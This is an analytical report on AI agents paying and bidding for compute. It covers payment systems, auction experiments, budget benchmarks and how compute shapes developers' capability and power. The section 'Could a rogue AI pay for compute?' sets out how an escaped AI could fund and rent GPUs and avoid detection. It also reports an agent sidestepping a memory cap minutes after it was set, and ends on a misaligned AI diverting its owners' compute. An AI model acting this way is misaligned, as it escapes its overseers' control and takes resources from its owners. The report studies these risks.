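ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November for American subscribers to its more expensive Pro plan, lets a Dot pay with a token that stands in for the user's card. According to *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026), the user has to check the items and the total and approve each purchase, for example with a fingerprint. The Dot can therefore choose what to buy but cannot pay without the user's approval. OpenAI expects that users will eventually set limits on spending, categories or time periods and let the agent make individual purchases within them. Amazon stops agents from buying on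 its platform, and United Airlines said it would block them from booking tickets.

Payment companies are already planning for agents that buy compute. In June 2026 Visa agreed to connect its payment tools to OpenAI's agents, with spending caps, merchant limits and rules about which purchases need approval. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reported that the setup could eventually let OpenAI's coding agents buy computing power or more inference. An agent that did this would be paying to run itself, but with its owner's money. Visa expected people to approve most purchases at first, according to Fortune (2026).

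Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up websites, is testing payments that need no such approval. *Cloudflare just announced a tool that lets businesses charge AI agents* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes a closed trial in which agents automatically pay small fees for online services in USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. Cloudflare had already announced agent wallets with spending controls, but *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (InfoQ, 2026) points out that the controls limit individual payments, not a series of them.

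A cap on each payment does not limit total spending, which matters for anything sold in small units, as compute is. If an owner caps each payment at $5, the agent cannot rent a thousand accelerators at once, but it can still rent one accelerator by the hour all year, making 8,760 payments of $5 for a total of $43,800. An owner who wants to limit the total has to cap it separately.

### Equal budgets for unequal agents

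If many agents compete for the same resources, the rules of the contest will matter as much as how much money each agent has. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, proposed rules that would keep wealth from influencing the outcome. They expect that agents will otherwise drift into the ordinary economy and bring their owners' unequal wealth with them. They propose instead a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets where agents trade with one another and designers control how much passes in and out.

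The proposal adapts a thought experiment by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in which shipwreck survivors receive equal numbers of clamshells and bid for everything on their island. In the sandbox, every user would receive the same amount of a special currency. Their agents would then bid for shared resources, which could include computing power, private datasets, specialised tools and priority in the queue for running tasks. Under Dworkin's envy test, the result is fair if no user would rather have another user's purchases and leftover currency.

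Suppose the pool holds 100 GPU-hours and 100 priority slots, and Ana and Ben have 100 credits each. Ana mostly wants computing, so her agent spends 80 credits on GPU-hours and 20 on slots. Ben's agent spends 20 on GPU-hours and 80 on slots. Each resource attracts 100 credits, so every unit costs 1 credit. Ana gets 80 GPU-hours and 20 slots, and Ben gets 20 GPU-hours and 80 slots. Neither envies the other, because each could have bought the other's bundle for the same 100 credits.

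If Ana has 300 credits instead and her agent divides them in the same proportions, a GPU-hour costs 2.6 credits and a slot 1.4. Ana gets about 92 GPU-hours and 43 slots, while Ben gets 8 and 57. Ben would now trade his share for Ana's if he valued 85 more GPU-hours above the 14 slots he would give up, but he cannot afford her share.

Google's internal market sets its prices in much the same way, but its administrators deliberately give some units more purchasing power than others. Tomašev and colleagues want equal budgets so that bids reflect how much users want something, not how rich they are. Scarce resources would then go to the uses that people value most.

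They also doubt that equal budgets would be enough. A more capable agent may bid more cleverly or get more work out of the same compute, and early studies found that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users. They fear that in an economy open to outside money, wealth would buy better agents, which would in turn bring in more wealth.

A small difference in ability can compound quickly. Suppose two agents start with 100 credits each and spend everything they earn on more compute. If one turns each credit into 1.2 credits per round and the other into 1.1, the better one holds about 70% of all credits after ten rounds. The market's operator could prevent this by cancelling old credits and issuing equal new ones each round. Each agent would then start every round with half the credits, although the better one would still do more with its half.

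The market would need other protections too. If users could freely exchange credits for ordinary money, the rich would again have more to spend, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest human oversight of such exchanges. Someone could also register fake users to collect their credits. A person who added 1,000 fake identities to a market with 1,000 honest users would control half the currency, so Tomašev and colleagues propose that people prove they are unique human beings before they receive credits.

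They also recommend that the law treat a coordinated group of agents as a single accountable entity, much as it treats a corporation, so that victims have someone to hold responsible. Depending on how lawmakers wrote the rule, it might also give these groups the legal identity they currently lack, which would let them hold accounts and sign contracts.

A larger difficulty is where the pool would come from. A provider that can rent out an accelerator for $5 an hour has no reason to accept credits it can't spend elsewhere, so a government, university or community would have to pay for the compute first. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that communities could tie their own currency to shared compute. Such a scheme could divide a public cluster fairly, but it would not affect the far larger amount of compute that companies sell for dollars.

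Other proposals use auctions to sell agents' work instead of compute. *Agent Exchange* (2025) describes a platform modelled on online advertising, where agents bid for users' tasks in real time. In one test in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026), a market of agents that all ran on a small Google model achieved 82% of the accuracy gain from using a larger model. Running the agents cost about a twentieth as much as running the larger model, or about a tenth including the system that assessed their work. Trade among cheap agents might therefore reduce how much compute anyone needs to bid for.

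### How well do language models bid?

Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, ran more than 1,000 auctions in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, played more than 5,000 bidders. They also tested four other models. They told each bidder what the item was worth to it, or gave it a clue when the value was uncertain, and asked it to maximize its profit. They compared the bids with those people made in published experiments.

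In a second-price auction, the best strategy is to bid the item's full value. People mostly bid more than that, while GPT-4o and two other models mostly bid less. GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before answering, bid almost exactly the full value. This kind of reasoning has since become standard, so current agents would probably bid well in a sealed auction with clear rules.

All five models were prone to the winner's curse, especially in first-price auctions. The curse arises when an item is worth the same to every bidder but nobody knows how much, so the winner tends to be the bidder who overestimated it most. This applies to compute because nobody knows what an accelerator will rent for in three years.

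Language models seem to be worse at open trading, where they have to react to other traders' offers. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated classic economic experiments with models in place of people, using double auctions, in which buyers and sellers both make offers. The models' prices approached the clearing price slowly or not at all, and the goods were less likely than in human markets to end up with the traders who valued them most.

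Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, studied a contest much like the division of a fixed supply of chips. Agents running on Google's Gemini Pro bid for shares of a fixed resource, modelled on network capacity, and each received a share proportional to its bid. When told to maximise profit in the current round only, the agents settled on bids where neither could gain by changing its bid alone.

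In the two-agent case, the whole resource is worth 2 to each agent, and the bids settle at 0.5. Each agent pays 0.5 for half the resource, which is worth 1, and makes a profit of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half but makes 0.9, and the seller's revenue falls from 1 to 0.2. When Yao and colleagues told the agents they could both gain by bidding less and suggested a strategy for doing so, the agents lowered their bids together over ten rounds.

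This kind of cooperation is fragile. If one agent bids 0.1, the other does best in that round by bidding about 0.35, which gives it a profit of about 1.2 and leaves the first agent with a profit of about 0.35. The suggested strategy guarded against this by telling agents to punish a rival that took advantage of them. The agents also did not reach the best joint result when they could see only the total of all bids. Buyers mostly agree compute contracts in private, so agents would find it harder to hold down compute prices than they did in the experiment, where the instructions had shown them how.

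### Agents on a budget

An agent that manages money also has to decide when to stop spending. In *R³-Bench* (2026), models worked on sets of six problems with one shared budget. When the budget was tight, most models missed problems mainly because they had already spent too much on others. Four models substantially changed their approach in only 38.5% to 63.4% of their attempts, and two others never did. *Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding* (2026) reports similar weaknesses in programming contests where agents spend credits on every second, code test and generated token.

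An agent without an owner would have to earn its budget too. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) describes a simulated labor market in which models bid for 16 jobs a round over 100 rounds. The two most successful models each won about 15% of the market, averaged over ten runs. The leader won its share by aggressively undercutting its rivals, which wins work but leaves less money for compute.

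In *The Energy Society* (2026), each agent uses energy from a reserve to generate tokens and gains more by completing jobs or receiving donations. It shuts down when the reserve is empty. Larger models consistently used more energy than they gained, even when the experimenters removed the extra charge for size. This suggests that a more capable agent won't automatically earn enough to cover its running costs, but the jobs were simulated, so it doesn't show that a large model would lose money in a real business.

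Agents that share an unpriced supply may use it up. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) put four copies of the same model in charge of a shared energy reserve that refilled over time, and told each to keep itself running. Agents from the GPT, Gemini and Grok families all preserved the reserve when it refilled fast enough, but took too much when it did not. The paper mentions pools of compute as another resource where this could happen.

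The auction closest to a sale of compute is in *Cost-Effective Communication* (2025), where agents working on a shared task bid for the right to send messages. Each message uses tokens, and therefore computing power. The agents learned to stay silent much more often with a budget of 100,000 tokens than with a million. But they were teammates, and their budget was only an experimental setting.

### Ten agents and 64 GPUs

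Agents did not spend money on accelerators in any of these experiments. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let agents compete for real accelerators through a queue instead of bids. In late September 2026 they gave ten agents, each running on a different model, six days to turn the same unfinished language model into a useful assistant. Each agent had 1,000 GPU-hours and $300 to pay for its own model's inference. The agents shared 64 GPUs and could hold up to 16 each, so they would have needed 160 for all of them to hold the maximum at once.

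The agents could not pay to move up the queue, and one job that needed eight GPUs waited almost 31 hours. They also could not trade GPU-hours. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash finished after 12 hours with 981 of its GPU-hours unused, while other agents ran out. A market could have transferred those hours to agents at the end of their budgets, but it would not have added any GPUs, so the queue would have remained.

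The budget covered GPU time but not the servers' ordinary memory, which agents could reserve for free. On one server, an agent powered by MiniMax M3.1 Flash ran four jobs that each used one GPU and reserved 120 gigabytes of memory. That left too little memory to use four other GPUs, so they sat idle and a rival's job could not start. Eight agents made similar requests, submitting 427 jobs in 24 hours that asked for more than 64 gigabytes per GPU.

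Huang and colleagues then limited reservations to 64 gigabytes per GPU. One minute later, the agent running on Grok 4.7 changed its jobs from one GPU with 80 gigabytes to two GPUs with 120.

Huang and colleagues report no sign that any agent meant to block its rivals. The blocking was a side effect of memory being free, but it was as bad as deliberate hoarding for the agent whose job could not start. A price on memory would probably have prevented most of the waste. The agents' quick response to the cap suggests that they will adapt to whatever rules a market sets and exploit any loopholes.

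The agents that used the most compute did not produce the best assistants. The correlation between GPU-hours and people's ratings was −0.21, which is indistinguishable from zero with only ten agents. The most successful agent, running on GPT-6 Astra, used 761 GPU-hours. Another agent stopped after 19 GPU-hours and produced a better-rated assistant than two that used about 1,000. In this contest, skill mattered more than the size of the compute budget, but every agent had enough compute to finish the task.

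### Could a rogue AI pay for compute?

Before the 2026 shortage, AI safety researchers argued online about AI systems that escape their developers, earn money and keep themselves running. An AI system that already runs inside a developer's company may use the company's compute without buying any.

One side thinks a rogue AI would be easiest to stop when it paid for compute. It might get money through crime, which is hard to prevent, but it would have to spend that money with sellers that governments can regulate. The more copies of itself it ran, the easier it would be to detect. To remain a threat, it would also have to improve as fast as the leading developers' models with far less compute. On this view, the ability to buy compute is a low threshold for concern, and people should worry more about AI systems that can hack at an expert level.

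The other side expects that efforts to cut off a rogue AI would only partly succeed. Chips are scattered among many owners in many countries, some sellers do little to check their buyers, and strict rules in one country might send business to another. One participant had rented 24 H100s the week before without an identity check. But the participants who made this case did not think a rogue system could get 5% of the world's GPUs, or enough to compete with a well-funded company. They expected its position to get worse over time as suppliers became more careful about who received newer chips.

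Both sides expect a rogue buyer to stay small. They disagree on whether governments could shut it down completely and on how much a small one matters. One participant worried most about a period in which governments had persuaded legitimate developers to slow down, because a rogue system would not slow down and might overtake them. The participant guessed that capable rogue AI systems would make a serious attempt at a slowdown about 20% less likely to work. The reply was that a world able to organise a slowdown could also cut rogue systems off from most compute. The participant agreed that this would reduce the danger but thought rogue systems might be harder to stop than companies, whose employees are easy to find.

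The 2026 market gives some support to each side. While hourly rentals were sold out, a rogue buyer would often have failed to get even a few accelerators. But this protection came from the shortage, not from anyone watching for rogue buyers, so it will weaken as new chips arrive.

### What $100 million a year would buy

At $5 per GPU-hour, roughly SpaceX's asking price for H200s in late 2026, renting one GPU for a year costs $43,800. A rogue system with $100 million a year could rent about 2,300 GPUs, compared with the more than 220,000 at Colossus 1.

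| Yearly budget | H200s at $5 per GPU-hour | Compared with Colossus 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 23 | 0.01% |
| $100 million | 2,283 | 1% |
| $1 billion | 22,831 | 10% |
| $9.6 billion | 220,000 | 100% |

The comparison overstates the rogue system's computing power relative to Anthropic's, because Colossus 1 includes newer chips than the H200 and Anthropic rents from several other suppliers. A small buyer without a credit history would probably also pay more than $5 an hour. At the late-November rate of $6.53 an hour, $100 million would rent only about 1,750 H200s for a year. That sum would have covered less than two and a half days of Anthropic's original rent to SpaceX.

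A bidder of this size could not move prices or keep a rival from getting the computing power it needs. By JPMorgan's estimate, suppliers will ship about 7,000 times as many AI chips in 2026 as the rogue system could rent.

But 2,300 accelerators are enough to run a capable model. Participants in the online discussion guessed that a very large model might take up 5 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 36 H200s and so require five eight-GPU machines. The whole budget would keep about 57 copies running, each able to work on several tasks at once. The copies could do a lot of ordinary work, or a lot of harm if they were good at hacking, but they would have far too little compute to train a model that could compete with the leading developers' models.

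The system could grow if it earned more than it spent. Its budget would have to double every year for just over seven years to reach $15 billion a year, the amount Anthropic first agreed to pay SpaceX. Developers' budgets are growing too, so it would catch up only if its budget grew faster than theirs. At that size, it would be one of the largest customers in the market and would face the identity checks that come with large contracts.

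## Does the bidder with the most compute gain the most capability and influence?

A developer can use the compute it wins to improve its models, through training runs and the experiments that come before them. It can also run finished models to produce answers and do work, and the number of accelerators limits how many copies can work at once. Extra compute has a different payoff in each case.

### How much compute a leading model takes

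Better algorithms have done more than extra compute to improve models in recent years, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

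An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second. At 40% of that speed, which is reasonable for a large run, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million GPU-hours. The 325,000 GPUs in SpaceX's June contract with Anthropic could finish it in nine days, even if all were H100s. At $5 per GPU-hour, the run would cost about $350 million. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so several runs of this size would use a small part of its budget. Most of the rest presumably goes to experiments and serving customers.

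Anthropic said most Claude models in 2026 used under 10²⁶ operations, but a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the online forum LessWrong notes that its strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. Anthropic credited human research for Mythos Preview's unusually large jump in ability, but a larger training run probably contributed too, according to Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. The 10²⁶ figure may also not apply to other developers. IT Home's *Anthropic Says Most Claude Models This Year Used Under 10²⁶ FLOPs* (2026, in Chinese) reported that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors.

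### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers usually measure algorithmic efficiency by how much training compute a model needs to reach a given level of capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single capability scale, on which the best models gained about 0.55 points a year. It estimated the effect of extra compute, with algorithms and data unchanged, from three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. On that basis, better algorithms and data added about 0.3 points a year, a little over half of the total, which is equivalent to the compute needed to reach a given level falling about sixfold each year.

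The remaining 0.25 points imply that training compute grew about 4.5-fold a year. This matches the long-run growth of four- to fivefold cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI might speed up its own development.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Depending on the Llama family, the range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* found only about 1.6-fold a year, but held the data and model size fixed. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. The highest estimate, about sixtyfold, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced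 AI. That paper measured how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls.

### How long a smaller budget delays a developer

Suppose a leading developer trains a model with *T* operations and a rival can afford only *T*/*R*. If efficiency grows by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years the rival's run achieves as much as (*T*/*R*) × *gᵗ* operations would have achieved at the start. It matches the leader's original model when *gᵗ* = *R*, which takes

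*t* = ln *R* / ln *g*

years. For a rival with a tenth of the compute and sixfold yearly gains, that is 2.30 / 1.79, or about 1.3 years.

| Source of the estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Delay with 1/10 of the compute | Delay with 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6× | 4.9 years | 9.8 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 1 year | 2 years |
| MIRI | 60× | 7 months | 13 months |

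A hundredfold disadvantage takes only twice as long to overcome as a tenfold one, because the gains multiply from year to year. The rival's compute may also grow. If it increases 4.5-fold a year and efficiency increases sixfold, the rival's effective compute grows 27-fold a year, and a tenfold disadvantage takes about eight months to overcome.

Above all, the formula assumes that the rival gets the same algorithms and data at the same time as the leader. If the rival gets them six months late, the delay grows by six months. A rival that never gets them has to make its own discoveries, and may fall further behind. The formula also assumes that a discovery helps a small training run as much as a large one, and that efficiency improves at a steady rate.

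The rate of progress has not been steady lately. OpenAI published a measure of how well its models predict text in its own codebase, covering 13 models since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the AI evaluator METR, found that the prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025. The measure combines the effects of algorithms, data and compute, so it cannot be used to tell which of them sped up.

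The leader also keeps improving while the rival catches up. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability from how long the follower will take to match the leader's. The second is much harder to estimate because it depends on the follower's future compute and talent.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute adds about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score. A developer with ten times its rival's compute and equally good algorithms would therefore score about 15 points higher, close to the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and the much newer Claude Opus 4.8. If algorithms improve faster for both developers equally, the rival reaches the leader's current score in fewer months, but a customer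 comparing their models on the same day still sees a gap of about 15 points.

Under the formula, the rogue AI system with $100 million a year also has better prospects. Its 2,283 H200s could do about 2.9 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, again at 40% of full speed, so a run of 10²⁶ would take three and a half years. After a year of sixfold gains, an equally capable model would take only about seven months to train. The rogue system would still need the leading developers' algorithms and data, as well as machines linked closely enough to train on, and the leaders would have newer models by then. But it could eventually match some models that were at the frontier in 2026. The LessWrong post raises a similar worry about plans to slow AI development by monitoring large clusters, since dangerous models may soon need too little compute to fall under the monitoring.

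### Do better algorithms need compute too?

Researchers discover better algorithms largely by running experiments, which use compute. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into the final training runs of released models, and the rest went into experiments and other work. If discovery depends on experiments, the developer with the most compute will tend to make discoveries first, and the others will have to wait for them to leak or be published.

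In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) examined whether research labor, including labor by AI systems, could make up for scarce compute. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers, where a second driver adds nothing without a second car. In their main model, labor could readily replace compute. In their alternative model, which allows for experiments needing more compute as the largest models grow, the elasticity was about zero.

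The choice between the two depends on whether small experiments show what will work in a large model. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. If so, a researcher with only a thousand accelerators may not be able to tell which ideas will work in a large model.

Some discoveries also help more in larger training runs. In one experiment that Epoch AI describes, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. A rival with a tenth of the compute would benefit less from the same discovery, so its delay would be longer than the formula gives.

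Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, doubts that scale-dependent algorithms matter much for whether AI could rapidly improve itself through better software alone. AI companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and their training runs do not grow enough in that time to distort the figures much. But the argument is about a company's own progress, so it does little to show how well a discovery made with large runs will work for a rival whose runs are ten times smaller.

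The best evidence that poorer developers can keep up comes from improvements in public training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models with each year's published recipe and public text collection from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Anyone can use these recipes and collections. But their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, ten million times fewer than 10²⁶, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data they do not share.

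No public study settles the extent to which compute limits research. Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring this by giving randomly chosen research teams inside a company more labor or compute, which would be expensive, or by asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of each.

### How far behind are developers with less compute?

Chinese developers offer a real-world test, because American export controls limit the chips they can buy. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Yet Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of only seven months from 2023 to about the start of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models (models anyone can download),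 many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or eight points on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI compares this to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Seven months is about half the 1.3 years that the formula gives for a tenfold disadvantage and sixfold gains. Growth in the Chinese developers' own compute could explain much of the difference. Larger Chinese companies such as Alibaba also have more compute than MiniMax or Zhipu, and they rent some of it abroad. The American companies' spending includes the cost of serving many more customers. Benchmarks may also overstate the followers' abilities, because developers can tune models to do well on popular tests.

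Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, makes the comparison harder to interpret because it can save a great deal of compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the original model's capabilities and took 3% of the compute to train. According to Fast Company Middle East, Google complained that one actor had prompted its Gemini model more than 100,000 times to work out how it reasons.

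In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, The Next Web reported. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. One American official told Reuters that Washington saw it as the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

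If the American official is right, the short delay is weaker evidence that a developer needs little compute, because the followers are benefiting from compute that the leader has already paid for. Distillation also does little to help a follower overtake the leader, since it passes on abilities that another model already has. A leader could prevent this by keeping its best models to itself, but it would give up the revenue that pays for its compute.

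The gap also seems to open and close in cycles. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* divides the history of language models into three periods, based on scaling, reasoning and agents. A leading developer pulled ahead at the start of each, and others then worked out what it had done and copied it. On this account, a large compute budget helps a developer make discoveries early and stay ahead for some months until others catch up.

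### More copies of the same model

Compute for running models has a more direct effect, because twice as many accelerators can do roughly twice as much work. Cunningham and colleagues write the amount of AI labor as *K* × *C*ᵞ, where *K* is the compute for running the model, *C* measures its capability and γ is how much capability counts relative to quantity. When developers have equally capable models, each developer's share of the AI labor equals its share of *K*. If three developers run equally capable models on 60,000, 30,000 and 10,000 accelerators, they have 60%, 30% and 10% of the labor.

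If developers' models differ, a better model can make up for having fewer accelerators. Cunningham and colleagues estimate γ at 0.15 to 0.3 when *C* is the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index, so each extra point on the index adds 16% to 35% to the work an accelerator does. A developer eight points behind would need 3 to 11 times as many accelerators to supply the same labor. They warn that the estimate is out of date and combines two separate studies, so the range is only a rough guide.

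Anything that makes models more alike, including distillation and published algorithms, makes the number of accelerators matter more. A poor developer might match a rich one's model within a year and still have a tenth of the AI labor, because copying algorithms doesn't give it more accelerators to run the model on.

A developer's share of compute only approximates its share of AI labor, because better software and chips suited to the task raise output per unit of compute. By Epoch AI's measures, the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while its compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. A developer that adopted these improvements early had more AI labor than others with the same number of accelerators.

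Extra copies also help less when some of the work has to wait for people. If a project's steps run one after another, with AI's steps taking 90% of the time and people's steps the rest, ten times as many copies would cut the project to 19% of its original time, and unlimited copies would cut it only to 10%. *My picture of the present in AI*, an online essay, estimated that AI made engineering at one developer 1.6 times as fast but AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, since progress also depends on experiments, data and larger training runs.

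AI labor can also go into research on better models. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. This creates a feedback loop in which better models help produce better algorithms, which improve the next models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how a technical advance can strengthen this loop by getting more research out of each unit of compute or by reducing the share of tasks that only people can do. The paper's model leaves out compute for experiments, so it cannot show whether a shortage of compute would stop the loop.

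Cunningham and colleagues calculated that for the loop to keep accelerating without more compute or people, each extra point on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold increase in productivity, which works out at about 9% per point over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Even that is probably an overestimate, but the figure has been rising. If the loop passed the 15% threshold, an early lead could widen by itself, and the developer with the most compute for running AI researchers would benefit most. Below it, a lead lasts only as long as the developer keeps outspending its rivals or keeps its discoveries secret.

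### Turning capability into influence

Owning a lot of compute does not guarantee influence. SpaceX earned money and gained some power over Anthropic by renting it a whole data center, but the customers using those machines were Anthropic's.

A capability lead may still matter a great deal while it lasts. Cunningham and colleagues argue that if AI progress accelerated, even small differences in developers' technical skill could become large differences in power. Regulators, courts and legislatures might adapt too slowly, and political leaders could use a temporary advantage to take control of institutions. A seven-month lead would matter if its owner could use it to gain something that outlasts it, such as a dominant share of customers, a military advantage or control over regulation. Otherwise, rivals with similar models would soon erode the advantage, and much of the benefit would go to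 customers through lower prices.

### Will wealth keep its power?

In the longer term, some writers expect wealth to matter more than ever once AI systems can do nearly all the work people do. In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024), Rudolf Laine argued that money is an unreliable way to get excellent work done today. Talented people are rare and hard to identify, and many care about things other than pay, so a poor newcomer with talent can still beat a rich incumbent. If AI could do the same work, anyone with enough money could rent as much talent as they wanted. The newcomer would then lose that advantage, because the incumbent could run more copies of the same system.

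Philip Trammell, one of Cunningham's co-authors, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a related argument about inequality in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). Workers receive more than half of all income in most rich countries, which limits the share left for owners. If machines could replace workers completely, nearly all income would go to whoever owned the machines, and people without property would have nothing to sell. Trammell and Patel expect inequality to keep growing unless governments cooperate internationally to tax capital heavily.

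On this view, bidding for compute is bidding for a lasting share of the world's labor. But in the shortage of 2026, much of the money developers spent went to the makers of chips and memory, who could not increase supply quickly. The owners of scarce factories, land and power connections might therefore gain more than people who only have money to spend.

The opposing camp expects owners to lose control, either to states or to the AI systems that manage their property. Owning a data center depends on a government enforcing property rights, which governments do partly because they need taxpayers, soldiers and investment. A government with AI systems to do its work and fight its wars would need private owners much less, and could take their compute or dictate its use. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed how much even a very rich company depends on a government's restraint. Owners who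 live abroad would be even more vulnerable.

Owners could also lose control without anyone taking their property. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people to work, buy, vote and fight. As AI takes over these roles, institutions may stop responding to human wishes even if no system rebels. An owner who lets AI manage a company because it makes better decisions would find those decisions increasingly hard to check, and a competitor that didn't wait for human approval would grow faster. The owner might keep legal ownership while the AI ran the company.

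Those who expect wealth to keep its power can argue that a reliable AI manager would serve its owner better than any human could. Governments also have reasons to respect property even when they don't need workers, since seizing data centers may scare off the companies that would have built the next ones. Neither argument protects the owner if the AI is misaligned. A misaligned system that ran a company's data centers could use the compute for its own purposes while the company still owned the chips, paid the bills and appeared to be the richest bidder.
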